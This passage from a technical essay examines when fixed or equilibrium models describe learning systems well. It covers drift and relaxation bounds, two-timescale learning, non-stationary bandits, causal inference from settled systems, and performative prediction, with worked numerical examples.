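The object-level variables can also lag when the rules that generate them change. Let μₜ be the actual distribution of the state at step t, and πₜ the stationary distribution of that step's rule. We measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Suppose that applying the rule once shrinks the distance between any two distributions to at most κ times its previous size, with κ below 1, and that the stationary distribution moves by at most δ per step.

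Before the rule acts, the distance from the actual distribution to the new stationary distribution is at most the old distance plus δ. The rule leaves its own stationary distribution unchanged, so applying it shrinks that distance to at most κ times as much. In the long run, the distance e therefore satisfies e ≤ κ(e + δ), which gives

e ≤ κδ/(1 − κ)

In Ånestrand's main example, with p = 0.1 and the best policy, A keeps its value with probability 0.9. Any deviation from its even long-run split shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, so κ = 0.8 and the relaxation time is about 1/(1 − κ) = 5 steps. If a system settles this quickly and changes in its rules move its stationary distribution by 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.004, so a forecaster who uses the current stationary distribution is wrong about the probability of any event by at most 0.4 percentage points. The bound is close to the relaxation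 time divided by the 1,000 steps the stationary distribution would need to cross its whole range, which is 5/1,000 = 0.005.

A change in the learner's policy also moves the stationary distribution, so the same sum indicates how slowly a policy must change for the state to keep up. It is only a guide, because the derivation assumes that the rules change independently of the state, whereas a learner's updates depend on it.

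Meeting the bound is sufficient for a good forecast but not always necessary. Ånestrand mentions a variable that never relaxes because it cycles through three values. A learner that can't see the current value and takes hundreds of steps to adapt would still respond to the average over the cycle, as the fixed model predicts.

### Fast and slow processes that affect each other

So far the target has moved regardless of what the learner does. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analyses two processes that influence each other, one of which moves much faster:

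xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ[h(xₙ, yₙ) + noise]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ[g(xₙ, yₙ) + noise]

The functions h and g give the average direction of movement. The step sizes aₙ and bₙ both shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that neither process stalls before it converges. The ratio bₙ/aₙ also goes to zero, which makes x the fast process and y the slow one.

*Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) restates the conditions under which a fast process x and a slow process y both converge. Both must stay bounded. When y is held fixed, x must have a single stable resting point, λ(y), and a small change in y must shift that point by no more than a fixed multiple of the change. When λ(y) replaces x, y must settle at a single point y* from any starting point. Then x converges to λ(y*) and y to y*. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) compares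 the two processes to a program that runs a subroutine almost to completion between steps of its main loop.

A temporally abstracted model needs this kind of result. Substituting λ(y) for x replaces a learning process with the policy it settles on, and λ serves as a stationarity relation. This λ comes from the learning rule, unlike the relation in Ånestrand's example.

If the learner also acts in an environment with a changing state, there are "essentially three timescales" (*Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, 2023): those of the state, the fast process and the slow process. If the slow process is a change in the environment's rules, these correspond to relaxation, learning and drift.

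The theorem requires the slow process to come to rest eventually, so it doesn't cover an environment that drifts forever. It also describes only what happens as the separation between the two speeds becomes infinite. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) adds a bound on the error after finitely many steps, but its two step sizes also shrink at different rates, so the separation still grows without limit.

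Actor-critic learning is a standard application. Borkar and Konda (1997) analyse its convergence as a two-timescale process in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*. The critic usually changes fast and the actor slowly. While the actor's policy y hardly changes, the critic's estimates approach the true values of that policy, λ(y), so the actor improves its policy using nearly correct estimates. If the actor changed as fast as the critic, it would be using estimates for an earlier policy.

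The version in Ånestrand's thesis requires only that both step sizes be positive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this version converges. Even with suitable step sizes, reward can have several local peaks as a function of the policy, in which case there is no single point where the actor must end up. Borkar's 2024 paper extends the analysis to cases where one or both processes fail to converge to a point, and describes their long-run behaviour using sets and distributions.

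A slow actor can also appear to have converged while it is still learning, which is a problem for Ånestrand's proposal to call the algorithm converged once nothing has changed significantly for a long time. If the actor's learning time is 100,000 steps, it covers only about 1% of its remaining distance over any 1,000 steps. An observer who watched for 1,000 steps could conclude at almost any point in learning that the actor had converged.

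A third fixed model, in which the critic has re-learned and the actor's policy is constant, is accurate over a period much longer than the critic's learning time but much shorter than the actor's. The program therefore has one adaptive component over this medium period and two over a long one. Anyone who claims that a fixed model of the program is useful needs to specify which model and over what period.

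### Options the learner rarely tries

In the tracking calculations, the learner received a noisy signal about its target at every step. A slot-machine player gets no signal about the machine it isn't playing, so it learns more slowly, especially when the machines are almost equally good.

Suppose both machines have payout rates near one half, so each payout has a variance of about 0.25. After n plays on each machine, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A true gap of g equals two standard errors when n = 2/g², which is 200 plays per machine for a gap of 0.1 and 20,000 for a gap of 0.01.

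*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses this difficulty to work out how well any learner can do when payout rates change. The paper divides T plays into batches. In each batch, one machine chosen at random pays out at a rate of 1/2 + ε, and all the others at 1/2. If a batch lasts about 1/ε² plays, it ends before any learner can reliably identify the good machine, and what the learner has found out is useless in the next batch. The learner therefore loses about ε per play on a large share of the plays.

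Shorter batches allow a larger ε, but they also make the payout rates move more in total. Besbes and colleagues limit this total movement to a variation budget, V. There are about ε²T batches, and the rates move by about ε between one batch and the next, so the total movement is about ε³T. Setting this equal to V gives a loss per play of about (V/T)^(1/3). With K machines, the total loss over T plays, known as regret, is of order

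(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

No learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than this. Besbes and colleagues construct a learner that achieves that order, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. When the payout rates never change, known methods achieve regret of order √T.

Regret compares the learner with a player who always picks the machine that is best at the time. A fixed model that assumes an optimal policy treats the learner as that player, so it overestimates earnings per play by the regret per play, even if its payout rates are kept up to date. If the rates keep moving by the same average amount per play, the guaranteed regret per play never reaches zero. It shrinks with the cube root of the rate of change, the same relationship as for steady drift with noise, so slowing the environment by a factor of eight halves it and slowing it by a factor of 1,000 divides it by ten.

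This is a worst-case result, and many environments will be easier. The variation budget also doesn't reflect when the changes happen. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two cases that use the same budget, one with gradual change throughout and one with all the change in the first third. The average drift rate is the same in both, but a fixed model made after the first third would keep going out of date in the gradual case, while it would be fine for the rest of the other.

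*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that lower noise makes payout rates easier to estimate, but even if payouts have no noise, players still need to monitor machines that might improve while nobody is playing them. Not knowing how much the environment will change also increases losses. For noiseless payouts, Zhang shows that a single policy designed without this information incurs a loss of at least order (T/K)^(1/4) compared with policies each designed for a known amount of change.

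### When slow change is not enough

The slot-machine program can miss an improvement however gradually it happens. Suppose machine B's payout rate creeps up from 40% to 90%, while A's stays at 60%. If q is the program's chance of choosing A, and a and b are the two payout rates, its number moves towards A by an average of

2[qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)] − 1

percentage points per play. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this is positive when q is above 80% and negative when it is below. The program has two stable states, one at each end. If it starts on A, it stays there and earns 0.6 coins per play when it could be earning 0.9.

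Slowing B's improvement doesn't help, because the improvement never pulls the program away from A. Bad luck eventually does, but this takes about 7,000 plays on average, compared with the 250 the program initially took to learn. If the program's steps were a tenth of the size, it would practically never switch. A fixed model that assumes the program follows the best policy is therefore wrong for a very long time, even in an environment that isn't changing. A model that included both stable states would be correct, but its user would need to know the program's history to tell which state applied.

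If B stays at 90% while A's payout rate slowly falls, the dividing line rises from its starting point of 80%. It is at 89% when A pays out 55% of the time, and it reaches 100% when A pays out 50%. The stable state at A then disappears, and the program moves to B within several hundred plays, unless chance has already sent it there. This is a tipping point, where a slow change removes the state that the system was following. Restoring A to 60% doesn't bring the program back. B would have to fall below 50% for that to happen.

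The slow change can also come from the learner. In *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*, a review across many fields, Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023) discuss adaptation as slow feedback on a system's state and point out that adaptive control can itself cause such transitions.

Near a tipping point, the four times also tend to fall out of order. For example, the equation x′ = m − x² has a stable resting point at x = √m, which disappears when m falls to zero. Small disturbances die away in about 1/(2√m) steps, so the relaxation time grows without limit as m approaches zero. If m falls at a rate ε, the resting point moves at a speed of ε/(2√m). The lag is this speed times the relaxation time, or ε/(4m), which reaches √m when m is about (ε/4)^(2/3). If m falls 1,000 times more slowly, the range of m in which tracking fails becomes 100 times smaller, but it doesn't shrink to zero.

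Relaxation times can also diverge without a sudden jump. In Ånestrand's example, deviations in A are multiplied by 1 − 2p at each step, so the relaxation time is about 1/(2p). It is 5 steps at p = 0.1 and 500 at p = 0.001, and at p = 0 the state never relaxes. With δ = 0.001, the bound on the forecasting error rises from 0.004 at p = 0.1 to about 0.5 at p = 0.001, which is almost no guarantee.

Even a constant environment doesn't guarantee that a learner's policy will settle. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky model someone who repeatedly chooses between two options, remembers their rewards and grows tired of whatever they have been choosing. They assume that the environment changes so slowly that the rewards are effectively constant. In the case they study most closely, where the options are equally good, the model can settle on an even split, get stuck on either option or switch back and forth forever,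 depending on the person's memory and taste for novelty. At the parameter values they analyse in detail, their stability conditions allow endless switching only if the memory for rewards is less than a third as long as the memory for past choices. These results come from a mathematical model, with no data on real people.

Finally, a fixed model can get the policy wrong when the options are almost equally good. In Ånestrand's example, the best policy reverses when r passes 0.25. When A = 0 and r = 0.26, choosing B = 1 earns a reward with probability 0.26 and choosing B = 0 earns one with probability 0.24. At r = 0.24, these probabilities are swapped. A small drift in r therefore reverses the policy the model predicts, while a learner that doesn't notice the drift loses only 0.02 per choice. The learner would need nearly 4,000 trials of each option to notice.

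The model then forecasts the reward almost correctly but gets the behaviour completely wrong. This error matters to people who care about the behaviour as well as the reward. For example, a recommender can get almost the same number of clicks from two videos when only one of them misleads its viewers.

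## Does a settled system still show what causes what?

In the examples so far, we knew how the learner updates, so we could work out the causal arrows from the learning process. Someone who studies a real firm, animal or trained program often has only records of its behaviour, mostly from after it settled. From those records, they can estimate the long-run frequencies correctly and still infer the wrong arrows.

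### A bathtub with the tap running

In 1994, Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon used a bathtub as an example. Suppose the plug is out, the tap adds 10 litres a minute, and 10% of the water drains away each minute. The tub settles at 100 litres, where outflow equals inflow.

Now someone widens the drain, so that 20% of the water leaves each minute. The outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute and the water level starts to fall. As it falls, the outflow drops too, to 13.7 litres a minute after five minutes and 10.5 after fifteen. The tub settles at 50 litres, with an outflow of 10 litres a minute again. In the long run, the size of the drain changes the amount of water in the tub but not the outflow, even though it acts directly on the outflow.

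Minute by minute, a tub's volume and drain determine its outflow. But if we recorded many settled tubs with different taps and drains, the outflow would always match the tap and have no relation to the drain. We would naturally infer that the tap determines the outflow, and that the outflow and the drain together determine the volume, which reverses the arrow between volume and outflow.

This pattern, in which a quantity responds to a lasting change and then returns exactly to its old level, is called perfect adaptation. It also occurs in chemistry. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) analyses an enzyme that converts a steadily supplied raw material into a product, which drains away. With the reaction rates simulated in the paper, its formulas imply that doubling the total enzyme from 1 to 2 units lowers the settled amount of raw material from 0.80 to 0.31 but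 leaves the product at 0.80. If an experimenter instead holds the raw material at 0.80, doubling the enzyme doubles the product to 1.60.

Perfect adaptation is a problem for methods that infer causal graphs from data. Many of them assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. The drain and the outflow violate this assumption because they are independent in data from the settled system, even though one directly affects the other.

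In *Causal Discovery and Prediction*, Blondel (2023) warns that observers can miss a causal relation if they start watching after it has reached equilibrium, and that an intervention can then make it visible again. Observers can also miss it by sampling too slowly. Someone who measured the bathtub once an hour would see almost none of its adjustment to the wider drain.

### Settle first or intervene first?

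In 2005 the computer scientist Denver Dash asked whether intervening on a causal model of a settled system gives the same answer as intervening on the original system and then letting it settle. A fixed model is safe to use for an intervention only if the two answers match.

For the bathtub, the model we read off the settled tubs wrongly predicts what happens when someone changes the volume. Suppose the tub has its original drain and someone holds the volume at 50 litres by bailing out water. In the model, the tap alone determines the outflow, so the outflow should stay at 10 litres a minute. In reality, 10% of the 50 litres drains away each minute, which is 5 litres.

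Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, explain what goes wrong in such cases. At equilibrium, the bathtub satisfies two equations:

0 = tap − outflow

outflow = drain × volume

The top equation is the rule for how the volume changes, with the rate of change set to zero. Nothing in this form marks it as the volume's equation, and readers can easily mistake it for the rule that sets the outflow. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with the variable whose rule produced it. Holding the volume at 50 litres then means deleting the equation labelled with the volume. The remaining equation gives the correct outflow of 5.

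Labels are enough only if the system settles after the intervention. Mooij and colleagues call a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state. To get an ordinary causal model, with one equation that determines each variable from its direct causes, they need a stronger condition. For each variable, the system must still settle into a single state when we hold all of that variable's direct causes fixed, perhaps along with some other variables. When this is true both before and after an intervention, the order of intervening and settling doesn't matter. If the system is also stable under the intervention, the model's solution is the state the system ends up in.

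A row of weights joined by springs, with friction, meets these conditions. If we hold one weight out of place, the others come to rest in new positions, and each position depends on those of its neighbours. The standard model of predators and prey fails. Its equations have an equilibrium with both species present, but the populations circle around it forever. If a gamekeeper holds the number of wolves fixed, the rabbits die out when there are too many wolves and multiply without limit when there are too few. (Mooij and colleagues mention only the extinction, but Blom and colleagues include both.)

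The conditions also require each variable to influence its own rate of change, which Mooij and colleagues call somewhat surprising. Otherwise, nothing would determine where the variable settles. The bathtub violates this condition when we treat the outflow as a separate variable, because the volume's rate of change is then the tap's inflow minus the outflow, whatever the volume is. If a pump removes 12 litres a minute, the tub runs dry, and if it removes 8, the tub overflows.

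We can avoid the problem by substituting the formula for the outflow into the rule for the volume. The volume then settles at tap ÷ drain, and the outflow is drain × volume. This fixed model correctly predicts the effects of changing the tap, the drain or the volume. It is wrong only about the pump, because it predicts that the tub will settle at 100 litres no matter how much water the pump removes.

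So the bathtub does have a good fixed model, but we can't tell it from the bad one by looking at settled tubs, because both models fit them perfectly. To choose between them, we need to know how the water moves. Even the good model leaves out how fast the tub settles, and Mooij and colleagues point out that systems with different dynamics can share the same equilibrium model.

### A learner that cancels disturbances

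A learner with a target can hide causes in the same way. Let D be the temperature a room would have without heating, and let A be the number of degrees that a program adds by heating it. The room's temperature is

Y = D + A

The program knows nothing about the weather. It compares Y with a target of 20 degrees and adjusts A according to

A′ = α(20 − Y)

With α = 0.1 per minute, the program's learning time is 10 minutes. If D is 12, the program settles on A = 8. If D then drops to 7, the room first cools to 15 degrees, then warms to 18.2 after ten minutes and about 19.8 after half an hour. The program eventually settles on A = 13.

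In settled data, the room is at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so neither D nor A is related to Y. An analyst with only these records could conclude that neither the weather nor the heating affects the room's temperature, even though the heating costs more in winter. To find the missing arrows, we have to stop the program from adjusting the heating. If we hold A at 8, every degree that D falls lowers the room's temperature by a degree.

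In the correct graph, D affects Y both directly and through A, and the two effects cancel exactly. A temporally abstracted model can include both paths because its builder starts from the learning rule. Someone inferring the graph only from settled behaviour would have no reason to draw either path.

In practice, the weather never stops changing, so some trace of its effect remains. Suppose D rises and falls in a regular wave, and let ω be 2π divided by the length of one cycle. The fraction of the swing that reaches Y is

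ω / √(ω² + α²)

If a cycle takes an hour, 72% of the swing gets through, but only 4% does if it takes a day. In the daily cycle, the remaining swing follows D's rate of change more than its level, and the correlation between D and Y is only about 0.04, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends equilibrium models to cases like this, where an intervention varies over time and the system settles into a changing pattern instead of a constant state.

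This complicates the claim that things change slowly enough. Slow change makes the fixed model's forecasts accurate because the learner keeps up with it, but the better the learner keeps up, the less evidence its behaviour provides about what it is responding to. A model inferred from the heating program's records could make nearly perfect forecasts even though its causal arrows were wrong. This differs from the slot machine example in the introduction, where the odds swapped every 100 plays and the model had the correct arrows but made bad forecasts.

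### Recording when an equation holds

Even a correct graph for the heating program can lead to a wrong prediction. The program's fixed model is A = 20 − D and Y = D + A. Suppose D is 12 and someone uses a powerful cooler to hold the room at 18 degrees. The model predicts that the heating stays at A = 8. In fact, the program still measures a room two degrees too cold, so it keeps raising the heating forever, or until the heater reaches its limit.

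Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models for this kind of problem. A causal constraints model is a list of equations, each with a record of the interventions under which it still holds. For the heating program, we could write:

- Y = D + A, unless someone sets Y.
- Y = 20, unless someone sets A.

If someone holds the room at 18 degrees, the second equation still applies and contradicts the intervention. The model then has no solution, which is correct because the program never settles. If someone holds A at 8, only the first equation remains, and it gives the right temperature. Blom and colleagues use an economic example with the same structure, in which supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price.

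Holding the room at exactly 20 degrees requires a further equation. There is then no error for the program to correct, so the heating stays at its previous level, which we can't work out without knowing the past. The final state of the enzyme reaction depends on the past even without an intervention. Some of the enzyme is free and some is bound to raw material, but the total is always the amount there was at the start.

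Blom and colleagues prove that no ordinary causal model of the reaction's four concentrations can represent how the settled values depend on the starting amounts. If we hold any three concentrations fixed, the fourth settles at a definite value, which determines its equation in the model. The four resulting equations don't contain the starting amounts, and together they have many solutions, so the model doesn't specify which one occurs. A causal constraints model solves this problem by adding the equation for the total enzyme, which holds as long as nobody sets the concentration of the free or the bound enzyme.

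For systems that follow deterministic equations, Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model of the equilibria always exists, although the model in their proof is little more than a list of the equilibrium solutions for each intervention. They acknowledge that these models don't yet have a graphical interpretation like that of ordinary causal models. This is a serious drawback for AI safety researchers, who use fixed models largely for their graphs.

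### Noise, delays and feedback

The systems in the last few examples come to rest, but most learners keep fluctuating. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Pisa, extends the theory to systems with constant random disturbances. It treats an ordinary causal model as a compressed version of a dynamical system, one that keeps the system's long-run behaviour and discards the timing.

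The main theorem covers linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of recent values plus noise. If such a system is stable, some linear causal model with the same graph matches its long-run averages. That model also matches the averages after an intervention, as long as the system remains stable.

The theorem uses averages because the effect of a delayed cause may not show up in values from a single moment. In an example Beretta takes from earlier work by Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, X is random noise, and Y is half of the previous step's X plus its own noise. X causes Y, but their values at the same step are independent. If the two noises are equally strong, averages of X and Y over long periods have a correlation of about 0.45, so the connection becomes visible. Averaging doesn't help with the heating program, because the room's average temperature over a long period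 is 20 degrees whatever the weather, which makes the effect of D even harder to see.

An intervention can also destroy the stability that the theorem requires. Beretta illustrates this with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The cart's position responds to the pole's angle and keeps the pole upright. If we hold the cart still, the angle grows by about 41% at every step and the pole falls. The equilibrium equations still have a solution, with the angle at −1.71 times the cart's position, so a user can't tell from them alone that the pole never comes to rest there.

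Beretta also considers gentler interventions that pull a variable towards a value without fixing it. In the pole example, a pull is harmless up to a strength of about 0.2, while one of infinite strength would hold the cart still. A test with a weak pull can therefore succeed even though the full intervention would be disastrous.

Systems in which no two variables affect each other, directly or through others, are safer. Beretta proves that a stable linear system of this kind stays stable whichever variables we hold or pull. But learning normally creates a loop, since the policy affects the outcome and the outcome affects the policy. We can remove the loop by folding the outcome into the learner's rule, as we did with the bathtub's outflow, though the model then no longer covers what happens when someone holds the outcome fixed.

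The thesis also has partial results for nonlinear systems without loops, and names nonlinear systems with feedback as its most significant open challenge. The slot-machine program is such a system, as are most learners of interest. The equivalence between dynamical systems and causal models excludes systems with long-term trends, so it doesn't cover an environment that drifts steadily in one direction.

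In the nonlinear part of the thesis, Beretta finds the settled distribution by holding a cause at some value and letting its effect settle. Beretta then treats the result as the distribution of the effect when we only observe the cause at that value. That step is wrong in general, and the reason bears on how slow the change must be.

Suppose unusual air temperatures fade over about three days, while a lake takes about 30 days to follow the air. If we could hold the air 11 degrees above normal, the lake would end up 11 degrees warmer. But on a day when the air happens to be 11 degrees above normal, the lake is on average only 1 degree warmer, because the air hasn't been warm for long.

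If the lake responded in three days and unusual air temperatures lasted 30, the observed difference would be 10 degrees. In general, for linear systems like this one, the observed effect is the effect of holding the cause divided by

1 + (time the effect takes to respond / time the cause lasts)

Beretta's step is therefore accurate only when the effect settles much faster than its cause changes. When the effect takes as long to settle as its cause takes to change, observation shows only half the effect. This agrees with the rule of thumb that each ratio of times adds an error about as large as the ratio itself.

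### Which arrows belong in the graph depends on the timescale

If a system's causes and effects operate at very different speeds, we can describe it with different graphs for different periods. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando developed the mathematics of this in 1961 for nearly decomposable systems, whose variables form groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

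In a simplified example, a building has two flats with two rooms each and loses no heat to the outside. Heat spreads between rooms in the same flat within about an hour, but takes about 100 hours to pass between the flats. The rooms in one flat start at 24 and 20 degrees, and those in the other at 18 and 14. After a few hours, both rooms in the warmer flat are near 22 degrees and both in the cooler one are near 16. After several weeks, the whole building is at 19 degrees.

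Simon and Ando showed that in the short run each group settles almost as if the others didn't exist. Over longer periods, the variables in a group move together, so one number per group is enough to describe the system. We need four temperatures to describe this building over an hour, two over a day and one over a month.

The arrows in the graph also depend on the timescale. Suppose every room is at 20 degrees, and then a heater holds one of them at 24. Five hours later, the other room in that flat is almost as warm, but the neighbours' rooms have warmed by less than 0.2 degrees, so a graph for the afternoon can leave out the arrow between the flats. After three weeks the neighbours' rooms are also close to 24 degrees, so a graph for the month needs that arrow.

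In 2020, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger used near-decomposability to argue that causal graphs are relative to a timescale, so a variable can be an outside influence over one period and an effect over another. The temperature next door is an outside influence over an afternoon, but over a month it is an effect of the heater. In the bathtub, the volume of water can be treated as fixed for a few seconds, and the size of the drain affects the outflow during that time. Over an hour, the volume is an effect, and the size of the drain no longer affects the outflow.

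This also explains why a learning program gains or loses adaptive parts depending on how long we watch it. But once we have specified the period and the intervention, a graph that gives wrong answers about what happens is wrong for that use.

In a later paper, *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger defends equilibrium models against Dash's criticism by distinguishing between holding a variable at a value and setting it once and letting it go. If someone scoops 50 litres out of the bathtub and walks away, the tub refills and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. The model we inferred from the settled tubs, in which the tap alone determines the outflow, predicts this correctly. It is wrong only if the person stays and keeps the volume at 50 litres. Weinberger argues that neither kind of intervention is more fundamental, so a model can be adequate even if it makes false predictions about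 holding certain variables fixed.

Equilibrium models seem to suit questions about lasting changes to a system that otherwise runs freely. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes Ryan and Dablander's equilibrium models as focusing on the long-term effects of interventions and as meant for data from a single point in time.

But the long term can be too far away to matter. In Beretta's example, a government fixes the number of births per year. The population's age structure would take about 110 years to settle, and by then later governments would have changed the policy. In the meantime, the size of the workforce and the cost of pensions depend on the transition, which an equilibrium model leaves out.

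The defence also doesn't cover switching off a program's updates, a common intervention on learners. Doing so holds the program's policy fixed, so it isn't a case of letting go, and the equilibrium model fails as it did for the frozen slot-machine program.

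## What if the learner's own decisions change its environment?

A bank's lending decisions can affect whether borrowers default, whereas the odds on a slot machine don't depend on who plays it. If the bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. When the bank retrains the model on the resulting loans, the data partly reflect its own earlier decisions.

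Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when an institution deploys a model with parameters θ, or in causal terms, the distribution under do(θ). They assume that the map D stays fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. The rule for how the world responds to a model is therefore constant, as Ånestrand's definition requires, and only the model and the data change.

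The institution deploys a model, collects the data that follow, chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and repeats. If retraining returns the model already in use, the model is performatively stable.

### How strong can the feedback be?

Suppose a property website publishes θ, its estimate of the average price of a flat, and sellers look at the estimate when they set their prices. The average sale price is then μ + εθ, where μ reflects outside conditions such as incomes and ε is the strength of the feedback. The website retrains by adopting the latest average:

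θ(next) = μ + εθ

With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, an estimate that starts at 1 moves to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and converges to 2. In general, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies the estimate's distance from that point by ε.

With ε = 1.2, the estimate goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and passes 30 after ten retrainings. There is still a stable point, at −5, but every retraining moves the estimate further from it. Outside conditions never change in this example, so slowing them down can't help. (Real buyers would run out of money at some point, and the straight-line rule would stop applying.)

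For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues use three constants:

- Sensitivity, ε: if two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance we would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β: moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. (The slope must also change by at most β when the parameters move by one unit.)
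- Strong convexity, γ: the loss is bowl-shaped, and its slope changes by at least γ for each unit we move the parameters.

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. If two models are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr. At the parameters that are best for one dataset, the average slope on the other dataset is therefore at most βεr from zero. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the best parameters for the two datasets are at most εrβ/γ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. For the website's squared loss, β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

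Even when feedback is weak, retraining may never settle if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is a straight line, so the best parameter is always at one end of its range. Each retraining then moves the parameter from one end to the other, between −1 and 1, forever, however small ε is. Neural network losses are generally not bowl-shaped in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

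Retraining can still converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues ran a credit-scoring simulation in which loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features to look safer. A version of retraining that takes one small step at a time converged when the feedback was weak, even though none of the feedback strengths they tried met the theoretical limit for that version.

Even when feedback is weak enough for repeated retraining to settle, it makes outside change harder to follow. If μ rises by v between retrainings, the website's stable point rises by v/(1 − ε), and the estimate trails it by v/(1 − ε)². This lag is v without feedback, 4v with ε = 0.5, and 100v with ε = 0.9. So at ε = 0.9, outside conditions must change 100 times more slowly than without feedback to keep the estimate equally close to its stable point.

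Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat drift and feedback together. In their model, a share w of the data comes from a source that drifts by itself and is unaffected by the deployed model. The condition for retraining to pull the model towards its current stable point becomes ε < γ/((1 − w)β), which doesn't depend on the speed of drift. A website's estimate with ε = 1.2 would stop diverging if more than a sixth of sales were unaffected by it, even if prices in those sales changed quickly. The speed of drift matters for the error, because the bound on the model's total excess loss grows with the total distance the stable point moves.

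Lee and Zrnic illustrate this with credit records from 30,000 people. When they redrew the independent part of the data at random in every round, retraining did better the faster that part's share shrank. When they used the same independent data in every round, retraining did better the larger that share was. The records are real, but a formula generates people's responses to the model, so the experiment checks the theory's logic but doesn't measure how strong such feedback is in practice.

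### Where retraining stops and where loss is lowest

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. This doesn't happen with the website, because its estimate shifts the average price without changing how much prices vary. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to give an example where a different model predicts its own data better than the stable model does.

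Suppose a model predicts a coin flip from a feature X that is either 1 or −1. It predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so a prediction further from ½ makes the coin more biased. The stable parameter, which retraining leaves unchanged, is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these values are 0.25 and about 0.33.

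When X = 1, the stable model gives heads a probability of 75%, which is correct. The lowest-loss model predicts 83%, while the true probability is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it has made the coin more predictable. The content recommender from the introduction has the same incentive to make its users predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the two points are at most a fixed multiple of ε apart if the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data. With strong feedback, they can be as far apart as possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be accurate about the outcomes it brings about, even within every subgroup, and still have the highest possible loss. For example, suppose an event always happens with exactly the forecast probability. Every forecast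 is then correct, but a forecast of 50% has the largest expected squared error, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none.

A fixed model that assumes the learner has found its best policy therefore needs a definition of "best." Ordinary retraining is a search for the stable point, while an institution that tries different models and compares their results after people have responded is searching for the lowest loss.

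### When people respond gradually

In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the population responds fully before each retraining. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model.

This makes the condition stricter, because the population's response to a prediction builds up over time. In their one-dimensional example, the outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current prediction), and retraining sets the prediction to the latest outcome. Each change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before, so the predictions converge only if ε is below ½, whereas the earlier condition allowed anything below 1. If the institution never changed its prediction, the outcome would settle at a level that moves by ε/(1 − ε) for each unit of prediction. At ε = 0.6 that is 1.5, which is above 1,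 so the predictions would diverge even if the institution waited for the population to settle before each retraining.

In another of their examples, the population closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap to its full response in every round. If we apply this to the website's rule and retrain every k rounds, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by

ε + (1 − δ)ᵏ(1 − ε)

The table gives this factor for δ = 0.1. A negative factor means that the prediction overshoots.

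| Feedback | Retrain every round | Every 10 rounds | Every 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ε = 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| ε = −1.2 | 0.78 | −0.43 | −1.19 |

With ε = 0.5, every schedule converges. If the website retrains every round, closing 99% of the gap takes 90 rounds and 90 retrainings. If it retrains every 50 rounds, this takes 350 rounds but only 7 retrainings. With ε = 1.2, no schedule converges, although waiting longer between retrainings slows the divergence.

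The bottom row describes self-defeating predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of route planning, where traffic predictions can cause jams that make them wrong. Suppose a road has a 20-minute delay when the forecast is zero, and each minute of forecast delay keeps away enough drivers to cut the actual delay by 1.2 minutes. If drivers respond at once, a forecast of 10 minutes leads to a delay of 8, a forecast of 8 leads to 10.4, and the swings keep growing. If drivers instead move a tenth of the way toward their full response each day, the forecast of an app that retrains daily settles smoothly at about 9 minutes. The forecast still settles if the app retrains every 22 days, but at 23 days or more the swings grow.

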